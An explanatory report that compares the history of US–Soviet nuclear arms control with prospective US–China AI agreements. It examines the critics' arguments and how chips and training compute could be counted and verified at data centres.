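# Whether AI arms control can be built step by step, as nuclear arms control was

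## How nuclear arms control advanced one agreement at a time

Step-by-step arms control means starting with a narrow agreement that two rivals can accept, expecting it to make broader ones possible. The standard example is the series of agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from 1963 to 2010. The first set up a communications line between the two capitals. Later agreements capped missile launchers, and eventually they reduced the number of nuclear warheads ready for use and let inspectors from each side visit the other's missile bases. Many people now hope that the United States and China can begin a similar series on artificial intelligence (AI), but others think that AI lacks the properties that made the nuclear series possible.

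### Arms control and verification

In 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin published what the political scientist Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, calls the most widely accepted definition of arms control. It covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, and to lower the political and economic cost of being ready for it. Under this definition, even a telephone line between rival governments can count as arms control. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, use the term more narrowly, for agreements by which states control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons.

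Arms control agreements are uncommon. Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, making them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Even when both sides would gain from restraint, each has a reason to cheat in secret, and a state that complies while its rival arms can end up worse off than if it had never signed.

The usual answer to this problem is verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. A good chance of being caught may deter cheating, and where it does not, early detection gives the other side time to respond. But inspectors who come to count missiles may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, told colleagues in 1988 that they would have to weigh how intrusive they wanted inspections to be against the effect of the same inspections on American security.

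Governments can avoid that drawback by monitoring each other remotely with their own equipment, such as satellites and seismometers, which needs no access to the other side's territory. Arms controllers call this "national technical means."

Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests, reduce misunderstanding without changing either side's capabilities. They are usually voluntary, but the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies was an unusually formal example. It let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties written for the US Congress, the members did not intend the flights to verify compliance with the limits in other agreements. President Eisenhower first proposed the idea in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected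 it as espionage.

### From the hotline to the first limits

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, identifies it as the event that convinced leaders to do more to prevent one. On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet representatives in Geneva agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow for use in emergencies. Under a 1971 update, the two governments added satellite circuits to the original transatlantic cable and radio telegraph circuit. The hotline did not limit any weapons, so neither side had anything to verify, but the White House presented it as the start of a series. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called it a "limited but practical step forward" and added, "We hope agreement on other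 more encompassing measures will follow."

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in the summer of 1963, prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It still allowed underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Distant sensors could detect the prohibited explosions, so neither government had to admit foreign inspectors.

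The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The five states that had tested one before 1967 kept theirs and agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and guard against its diversion to weapons, checks that the non-nuclear states keep their promise. Each of these states declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors visit the declared sites to measure it and compare the results with the state's records.

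Inspection on the ground therefore began early, but only countries that had given up nuclear weapons were obliged to accept it. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a large secret weapons programme that annual inspections of the country's declared facilities had almost entirely missed. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

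The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to limits on the superpowers' own arsenals. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington policy organisation, the talks began in November 1969 and produced two agreements by May 1972. The Interim Agreement, usually known as SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, on land and in submarines, for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side's defences against such missiles to two sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the worry was that missile defences might set off a costly arms race or give one side a reason to strike first. To check compliance with both agreements, each government relied on its own intelligence, above all on satellite images, which showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried.

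SALT I left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States, 1,618 against 1,054 on land, and Congress responded by requiring equal limits in any future agreement. SALT II, completed in June 1979 after seven years of negotiation, met that demand with a common ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250 by 1981. Verification again depended on national technical means. Some critics objected that the ceiling matched what the two sides had already deployed. Others feared that the larger Soviet land-based missiles could still carry far more warheads than the American ones. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration, and it never entered into force.

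The critics of SALT II had a point that applies to much of the series. The Congressional Research Service judges that the Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to significantly change its planned nuclear forces, but that the negotiations were often one of the few channels of communication between the two governments. If so, the early agreements limited the arsenals less than their titles suggest, and a good part of their value came from the negotiations themselves.

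### Inspectors at the missile bases

Talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe opened in 1980 and broke down in November 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out over the arrival of new American missiles. They resumed in 1985. The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev accepted much of what the United States had asked for, including intrusive verification. Vaynman describes a meeting in a Miami hotel in September 1987 at which President Reagan's advisers put treaty compliance at the top of their list of open questions and still argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

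The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December, required both countries to eliminate all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles. The Soviet Union destroyed roughly 1,750 missiles and the United States 846, all by May 1991. For the first time, the two sides inspected each other's missile sites. They exchanged detailed data on the missiles and their locations, made short-notice visits to sites named in the treaty, and kept monitors permanently at the gates of one missile assembly plant in each country.

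The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, applied these methods to the long-range weapons that mattered most to both sides. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Satellites still supplied most of the information, while data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections supplied much of what satellites could not show. The Congressional Research Service notes that a determined cheat could probably have hidden some kinds of violations, and that verification was meant to deter and detect those large enough to matter militarily.

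The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing START I, leaving about 30 per cent of the weapons covered by the treaty in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. All three agreed to give them up and join the NPT as non-nuclear states. START I entered into force in December 1994, and the parties finished the reductions on schedule in 2001.

In 28 years, Washington and Moscow had moved from communication, to limits that each side monitored from outside, to inspections at each other's bases. Baker similarly finds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. He also finds no known major failure in the strongest systems, though some of their predecessors missed serious violations.

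Progress was less steady after that. The two presidents signed START II in January 1993, but it never entered into force. In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences, and Russia responded by abandoning START II. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of the same year set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads for each side but contained no verification provisions. The INF Treaty lapsed in August 2019, after the United States had accused Russia for five years of testing and then deploying a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own.

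New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in Prague in April 2010, restored inspections, allowing each side up to 18 a year at short notice. It also limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, meaning those on missiles or assigned to bombers ready for use. Both countries met the treaty's limits by the deadline of February 2018, and in 2021 they extended it for five years, the only extension it permitted.

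The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the numerical limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep observing those limits after the treaty ended if the United States did the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). New START expired on 5 February 2026. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration has since failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons. Anyone who uses the series of nuclear agreements as a model for AI also has to account for how it ended.

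Scholars disagree about how much the early agreements caused the later ones. Lamberth and Scharre call arms control "path dependent" and say that US–Soviet agreements fostered further ones, while Vaynman argues that the INF Treaty came about because political upheaval in each country had made the other unsure of its intentions. The sequence alone therefore does not show whether one agreement leads to the next.

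### What an AI model is made of

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A developer trains one by running a learning algorithm over a very large body of data, using thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Training repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. The result is a computer file containing the weights.

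A missile is a heavy object kept in a silo, on a vehicle or in a submarine. Building another one takes more parts and factory time, whereas copying an AI model takes only storage space. The same model weights can also be used in an office or by an army, which is why Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity rather than to a distinct military technology such as the submarine. The physically bulky parts of AI are the chips and the buildings that house them. Baker concentrates on training that uses very large numbers of these chips, because verification looks relatively tractable there.

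### The first US–China agreements on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Even so, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called "a breaking of the seal".

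The next step came at the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, where both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments gave the dialogue different names, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes as "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since listed the dialogue's aims, which include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

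None of this limits what either country may build. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the summit's results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow didn't limit weapons either, but nine years later the two governments had agreed to freeze the number of their missile launchers. Can US–China agreements on AI follow a similar course?

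## The argument that AI cannot follow the same path

Some people see the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons as the start of a new series of agreements. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, calls human control of these weapons a "modest but significant entry point" for wider arms control talks. Critics answer that AI lacks the properties of nuclear weapons that let one agreement build on another.

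### The premises

Neither side usually explains how an early agreement helps produce a later one. The nuclear record suggests three answers, though this division is the report's own inference, not a finding of any scholar in the debate.

An early agreement can settle on a unit that both sides can measure, as SALT I did with missile launchers, which SALT II later counted. It can also produce a record of compliance, which makes a larger promise look less risky. For example, Baker reports no clear violations of the treaties that banned nuclear tests.

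The remaining possibility is a working institution, with staff, procedures and legal powers that governments can later extend. The IAEA's first inspection system covered only research and experimental reactors, because many governments resisted inspection. Over the 1960s the system grew to cover every nuclear facility a state declared. The agency now relies on short-notice inspections, which governments at the start would have seen as an unacceptable breach of sovereignty, according to an IAEA history that Baker quotes.

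With these three things in hand, the critics' argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An early agreement makes a later one easier by providing a measurable unit, a record of compliance or a working institution.
2. AI has no unit that two governments can count as they counted missile launchers.
3. AI is dual-use, meaning that the same model serves civilian and military purposes, so an inspector who finds one learns little about whether its owner is breaking a promise.
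4. AI changes faster than governments negotiate, so a limit may be out of date before it takes effect.
5. The AI commitments that rivals accept most easily concern intentions, such as keeping a person in charge of nuclear launch decisions, and outsiders cannot observe an intention.
6. Therefore early AI agreements provide little that later ones can use.

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made part of this case in 2023. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises their argument that nuclear weapons need large physical plants while AI is digital, and that AI advances too quickly for slow negotiations. Kissinger and Allison added that governments developed nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are developing AI. They still recommended opening talks with China. On the fifth premise, SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research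 institute, likewise finds that existing initiatives on AI in nuclear systems have mainly concerned human control.

The argument is weakest on institutions. Nothing about AI prevents Washington and Beijing from setting up a permanent office with a telephone and a staff. The 1963 hotline did not require either side to count weapons, yet it eventually led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987. Critics of the step-by-step approach can reply that one channel of communication simply led to a better one, and that neither limited any weapons.

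The first premise may also be incomplete. Lamberth and Scharre point out that rivals have sometimes restrained themselves without a formal agreement, and that long-standing practice can become customary international law. If Vaynman is right that political upheaval produced the INF Treaty, states might also one day agree to limit AI without first making a series of smaller agreements. Limits on AI could therefore be possible even if AI cannot follow the same path as nuclear arms control.

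### Three claims that critics run together

Sceptics about AI arms control tend to move between three claims:

- No AI agreement can be verified.
- Narrow agreements, such as incident channels, work well enough but do not lead to limits on what a country may build or use.
- AI can follow the nuclear path, only more slowly and with more preparation.

The conclusion depends on how strictly one reads the premises. If AI has no countable part at all, governments cannot verify a numerical limit on it, however they arrive at one. If AI merely lacks a good unit to count so far, the premises show only that arms control will take longer to build. The two conclusions also have different practical consequences, since a government that thinks verification is impossible may still want a hotline.

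### Whether anyone could verify an AI agreement

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026) that meaningful verification is almost impossible against an adversary, and impossible for AI. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that suits the "count-and-cap verification logic" of arms control, as used in SALT and START.

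They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, and that states compete over the computing power, chip factories, engineers and electricity that go into it. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email or help to design a protein, and an inspector would find the same inventory whatever its use. They conclude that computing time, model weights, talent and power supply are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings."

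According to a note at the end of the article, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing these passages, and the authors edited it. The ideas came from a conversation between one of the authors and the model. This is a reason to judge the reasoning on its merits and give less weight to the authors' credentials, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The argument is weaker for chips. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China access to AI technology through strict export controls, and they think proper enforcement could preserve the Western lead in key inputs for close to ten years. If governments can police chips that well, chips are at least partly countable. Support for export controls does not flatly contradict the argument, since stopping a sale is easier than finding a chip already inside a rival's territory, but it does leave room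 for some inspection of hardware.

Much of the rest of their case is about China. They expect Beijing to sign an agreement and then cheat, as they say the Soviet Union did. That objection applies equally to nuclear treaties, so it cannot show that AI is different. They also judge that Soviet and Russian compliance was extremely poor, while Baker reports that both superpowers are widely thought to have mostly complied with the limits on their arsenals.

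*AI Dialogue with China*, by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, also argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", the measure the 1922 naval treaty used to limit battleships. R Street published it in the week before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, so it predates the September agreements. A model's parameter count, meaning how many numbers make up its weights, is a weak guide to what it can do. R Street adds that a research programme that complied with a treaty would look just like one that did not, and cites the naval treaty and the 1972 ban on biological weapons as warnings. Parameters are only one possible unit, though, and a poor one; Baker proposes counting chips.

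Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, explain that AI inspectors still lack the kind of instrument nuclear inspectors had. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how an AI model operates from its internal numbers, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

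Fujimoto and Benz write that "the timing for AI arms control may not be now", since governments are still working out what they want from AI in national security, but they urge AI researchers to develop the missing tools. However, their comparison holds AI to a higher standard than missiles. They look for a method that would detect harmful outcomes in advance, whereas inspectors used the neutron detector only to identify which missile they were looking at. Under an agreement that limited hardware, AI inspectors would have a similarly modest job.

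In 2023, when apparently nobody had looked closely at this side of the nuclear comparison, Baker made the detailed case that verification is possible. He listed the objections that nuclear verification had met and asked for each whether AI would face anything worse. One objection was secrecy. Owners of data centres may not want to reveal where their chips are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, and under New START, inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid the design. Baker also roughly calculated that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than states already accept paying for nuclear inspections.

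Baker concludes from this that two preparations, if they succeed, could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that governments managed in the nuclear case. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways of checking chips without exposing secrets. To make up for missing precedents and legal powers, governments would have to set up an incomplete verification system that they could easily strengthen later, as the IAEA did with its own. He calls these "tall orders." His focus on large-scale training also leaves out most of what an army might do with a finished model.

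Baker did this research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, which would be subject to such rules, but he acknowledges where the comparison fails. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, while chips give off nothing similar. AI looks easier in one respect, because fewer companies and countries help make advanced chips than supply and process uranium. Baker shows that negotiators have overcome similar objections before, but that history cannot show that the chip-checking methods will work, because engineers had yet to develop them.

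### Whether small agreements lead to limits

A hotline sets no limits, so it can be useful even if limits on AI cannot be verified. R Street Institute supports continuous dialogue and crisis channels with China, and says the Cold War hotline was valuable for crisis communication, "not for producing arms control treaties." But its main worry is that AI talks will drift towards binding limits that the United States would keep and China might not. That worry makes sense only if small agreements can lead to larger ones, so R Street accepts this political part of the step-by-step argument, though it thinks the result would be bad.

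Erica Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks (2026) after the September summit, does not regard the new dialogue and incident channel as arms control, and she doubts that limits are likely. Great powers have shown little interest in new treaties since New START expired. AI's many uses make cheating hard to detect and governments reluctant to disclose what they have, and no government knows how much military advantage it would give up by accepting limits. She prefers confidence-building measures. Some of these obstacles come from AI itself, but the lack of interest in treaties is political and could change even if the technology did not.

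Some Chinese scholars expect more from a modest beginning. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests that agencies in both countries first name emergency contact points for AI, which could later develop into a more formal system of crisis communication. Like the growth of the US–Soviet hotline, this would be progress from one form of communication to another. Xiao finds the main obstacles to preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals "less technical than political."

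The few US–China steps so far are consistent with both sides of the argument. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter article, credits the official talks of May 2024 with a later agreement, presumably that November's statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the September 2026 summit, the Chinese government's account said that AI in general "must be kept under human control," as War on the Rocks reports. One step does seem to have prepared the way for the next, but while the subject has widened, neither government has anything more to check.

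### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy list much the same differences as the premises above, and add the leading role of private companies and the lack of agreement about how dangerous AI is. Many of the works describe verification as a problem. To address it, several focus on physical inputs, above all chips, rather than software, while others propose limits only on specific military uses.

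Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite these differences. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It also provides warnings, and researchers learn something useful even when they find that a nuclear method would fail for AI.

This is a good argument for studying nuclear history but a weaker one for following the same path with AI. A critic could accept the whole argument and still expect no series of agreements on AI to emerge. The review also excluded works that made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, so it may have missed some of the most thorough sceptics.

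According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a multilateral AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability would mean for AI. If they are right, better inspection tools would not be enough to bring about an agreement.

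Hatz searched only for works in English, but the debate in China is similar. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su and Jia (2025), both at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warn of a "nuclear analogy trap." They argue that people who stress that AI and nuclear technology are both disruptive overlook real differences in how the two work and what effects they have. They add that treating the United States and China like the Cold War superpowers oversimplifies the world and ignores other countries. They still want international cooperation on AI safety, with methods that suit AI.

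In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a study of AI in American weapons, Ding and Jiang (2025) expect military AI to make technology harder to control and arsenals less transparent. They recommend that China strengthen its own AI-enabled forces and also promote a global framework for military AI. According to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang proposes in a 2026 brief that the two leaders reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and that their governments then explore further commitments. This step-by-step plan starts with the kind of promise that, according to the fifth premise, cannot be checked. CISS, the Tsinghua University centre where Xiao is deputy director, names verification and a lack of strategic trust as obstacles to work on AI and nuclear weapons.

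The Chinese government has favoured international rules on military AI for some years. Zhu (2021) records in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* that China's disarmament ambassador submitted a position paper on the subject to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons in December 2021. Dodge and Hochberg believe Beijing wants such rules to slow its rivals while it cheats. Published papers cannot prove what a government intends, but Chinese scholars evidently see some of the same technical problems as the American critics.

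### Evidence for and against each claim

A single working example could refute the claim that no AI agreement can be verified. Suppose American and Chinese engineers tested a way of confirming how many advanced chips a data centre held, or how it had used them, while the hosts tried to cheat and the visitors tried to learn secrets. If the method still worked, verification would be possible for at least some agreements on large-scale training. It would be unfair to require perfection, since verification under START I was not perfect either. Repeated failures would support the critics, as would evidence that developers could build dangerous systems with too little hardware to detect.

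If a later agreement reused an earlier one's definition of an AI incident, its testing methods or its staff, that would be better evidence that narrow agreements lead to limits than the order of their dates. The critics would have a strong case if the two governments used their incident channel regularly for a decade without any such reuse. The next exchange, due by November 2026, comes too early to show much.

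The claim that the path is merely slower needs a time limit, because otherwise any delay is consistent with it. Progress on Baker's two preparations would support the claim, especially if both governments agreed to a small inspection arrangement and later widened it. The claim would look doubtful if each proposed unit stopped tracking what AI systems can do before governments had finished negotiating over it. SALT II took seven years to negotiate, so a unit might have to last about that long.

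## What can be counted: launchers, warheads, chips and training runs

To limit weapons by number, two governments need a unit that each can check in the other's territory. American and Soviet leaders feared the damage the other side's arsenal could do, but no satellite or inspector could measure that directly. Their negotiators therefore chose things that were easier to observe, such as missiles, and wrote counting rules that set how much each one counted toward a treaty limit.

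### Counting rules in the nuclear treaties

SALT I set its limits in launchers because satellites could photograph missile silos. It also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, but it set no limit on bombers or warheads. Article IV, as published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, let both sides modernise and replace the missiles in their launchers. Each could therefore add warheads by fitting several to one missile, without building a new silo, and critics complained that the satellite counts covered only silos.

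START I also counted warheads, mostly by assumption. Each side counted the other's launchers, assumed that every working launcher held a missile, and multiplied by a set number of warheads for that type of missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). For existing types, the two sides recorded this number in a shared database. For a new type, it was the largest number of warheads the missile had carried in a test flight, with a minimum based on how much weight the missile could lift, according to the official text in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*. If a missile performed the manoeuvre for releasing a warhead during a test, that added one to its number even if it released nothing. Each side tracked the other's test flights by radar, according to Baker, so it could watch for these manoeuvres.

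The rules also set when a weapon started and stopped counting. A silo began to count when builders finished pouring the concrete or twelve months after they started digging, whichever came first. To stop it counting, the owner had to dig it out to a depth of at least eight metres or blow it up to a depth of at least six. These definitions were reliable but sometimes gave odd results. After the US Navy converted four Trident submarines to another role, 96 launch tubes that could no longer hold the missiles still counted as deployed launchers, according to the U.S. State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010).

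The 2002 treaty had no such rules, and the two governments counted different things. The United States included bomber weapons stored near their aircraft, while Russia left out all bomber weapons. Each could still honestly report a total within the treaty's range.

New START went back to a shared definition, counting the warheads actually on each deployed missile. Up to ten times a year, inspectors from each side could check the declared numbers by visiting a base, receiving a list of how many warheads each missile there carried, and choosing one missile at random to examine.

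Sampling is much more likely to expose large violations than small ones. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors made ten independent random choices over a year. The chance that all ten would miss is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the inspectors would have about a 65 per cent chance of catching the violation that year. If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, their chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

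### A tally of the American arsenal

On 1 March 2022, the United States declared 1,515 deployed warheads under New START. The Federation of American Scientists' *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance* (2022) estimates that submarines carried 1,068 of them. The official total also included 45 for bombers, which leaves 402 for missiles in silos:

1,068 + 402 + 45 = 1,515

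The figure for bombers is a convention. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found none, and the negotiators had to pick some number. They picked one per bomber, although the Arms Control Association notes that a bomber can carry up to 16 to 20 weapons. Other rules would have given very different results for the same 45 aircraft, supposing that all of them could carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles:

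| Way of counting 45 American bombers | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Weapons on board on an ordinary day | 0 |
| New START, one per bomber | 45 |
| START I, ten per bomber with long-range cruise missiles | 450 |
| A full load of 20 per bomber | 900 |

With the missiles unchanged, the American total could have been anything from 1,470 to 2,370.

Whichever rule applied to bombers, the treaty did not count weapons in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimated the whole American stockpile at 3,708 warheads, so the official count covered about two-fifths of it. The count could also change while the arsenal stayed the same. It had risen by 126 in six months, probably in part because one submarine had returned from a long overhaul.

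Even so, the two governments kept exchanging these numbers after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In September 2022 they declared 1,549 Russian and 1,420 American warheads, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Russia stopped providing its figures only after it suspended its participation in February 2023.

These units measured danger only indirectly. They were useful because a country cannot fire a long-range missile without a launcher, and because launchers are hard to hide. Similarly, whatever governments fear about AI would have to depend on the thing they count, and that thing would have to be hard to hide.

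### Why chips are easier to count than models

A trained model is very easy to conceal, because its owner can copy the file to another country or put it to a new use without an inspector noticing. Critics who say that AI has no equivalent of the missile launcher are right about models.

But a model file does nothing until someone runs it on chips, and every running copy occupies some of them. Training a model also takes chips. A limit on chips would therefore restrict how many copies a country can run at once and how large a model it can train, however many copies of the file exist.

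*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that specialised chips do AI work much better than other hardware, and that controls on a physical object are easier to verify than controls on data or algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that the alternatives to chips are harder to verify because electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space.

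Outsiders can spot large data centres from above, and a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. Buildings and power lines therefore help outsiders gauge a country's capacity, but show little about what the chips are doing. To limit the training of powerful models, governments would need to estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. They could do this by counting hardware and multiplying, much as START I's negotiators did for warheads.

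### From chips to training runs

The calculation needs the number of chips, how long they ran, and how fast they worked. Suppose a chip similar to Nvidia's H100 performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second. This is below the chip's advertised peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip performs about 3.5×10^19 operations a day.

One proposed AI treaty sets thresholds at 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP. Based on one chip's daily output, reaching the higher threshold would take about 29,000 chip-days, for example 1,000 chips running for 29 days. Reaching the lower one would take about 290 chip-days.

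| Number of chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 days | about 8 years |
| 128 | 2.3 days | 226 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |

A treaty would need an agreed speed for each type of chip, because newer chips are faster and a chip's useful speed also varies with the job. The figure would be a convention, like the number of warheads START I assigned to each type of missile, and negotiators could set it high as a precaution.

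The choice of threshold matters a great deal for verification. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to work that uses thousands of high-end chips over several months. At the speed assumed above, even the smallest such project, with 2,000 chips running for 60 days, would perform about 4×10^24 operations, four times the higher threshold and about 400 times the lower one. They warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

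### Six ways to check a data centre

Baker wrote in 2023 that engineers still had to develop ways of checking chips without exposing secrets. The 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues is a detailed plan for that work, based on published research and 18 interviews with experts. It had not yet gone through formal peer review.

Under the plan, the owners and users of large groups of AI chips would report in confidence what they have and what they do with it. A verifier would then have to establish four things:

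1. The developer really did the work it reported.
2. That work followed the rules, for example because the model passed a required safety test.
3. Nobody used the reported chips for something else on a large scale.
4. Nobody has a large collection of chips that they failed to report.

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check.

The authors then describe six "layers", which are largely independent ways of carrying out all four checks. One relies on features inside the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which can then keep a signed record of the chip's activity. Confidential Computing, which includes secure boot, lets a verifier test a model without gaining access to its weights. Some versions of these features are already common, but the authors expect skilled attackers could break them. Governments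 might also distrust the chip's manufacturer, and they might have to replace chips that were not secure enough.

Network taps and analog sensors would go on the outside of existing chips. A network tap copies the data that chips send each other, so that a secure computer can compare it with the reported work. Analog sensors measure quantities such as power use, which the verifier uses to estimate the total computing the chips did. The verifier also repeats samples of the reported work on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match and the reported jobs add up to the estimated total, the chips had little computing capacity left for a secret job.

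The share of chip time that a verifier can safely leave unexplained depends on the size of the site. A data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips has 300,000 chip-days to account for every 30 days. If the verifier can confirm 97 per cent of them, 9,000 remain unexplained, which is too few for a training run of 10^24 FLOP but enough for about 30 runs of 10^22. At a centre ten times as large, the same 3 per cent gap would leave 90,000 chip-days, enough for three runs of 10^24. The largest developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, so verification at these thresholds would have to be extremely precise.

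The other three layers rely on people, through protected whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. They need little new technology and could start soonest, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those in charge. The technical layers would still require engineers to build suitable taps and sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, trusted clusters and software that detects faked jobs. Baker and colleagues concede that a determined state could probably get around these layers until this work is much further along.

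### How soon inspections could begin

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) start with a method that needs no new technology. If governments allowed it, inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. They think such physical access can often make up for missing technical tools, but they assume that leaders strongly want an agreement.

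They also describe a way of locating chips from a distance. A chip answers signals from servers around the world, and because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. But if an attacker extracted the secret key that identifies a chip, another device could reply in its place, so chips would need better protection against tampering than they have now.

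Another of their proposals limits how chips communicate. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, whereas answering users' questions mainly requires sending text in and out. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but give the group only a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart believe this would require only small changes to existing technology. By itself, such a group would need 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP but less than three to pass 10^22, so the method suits only the higher threshold.

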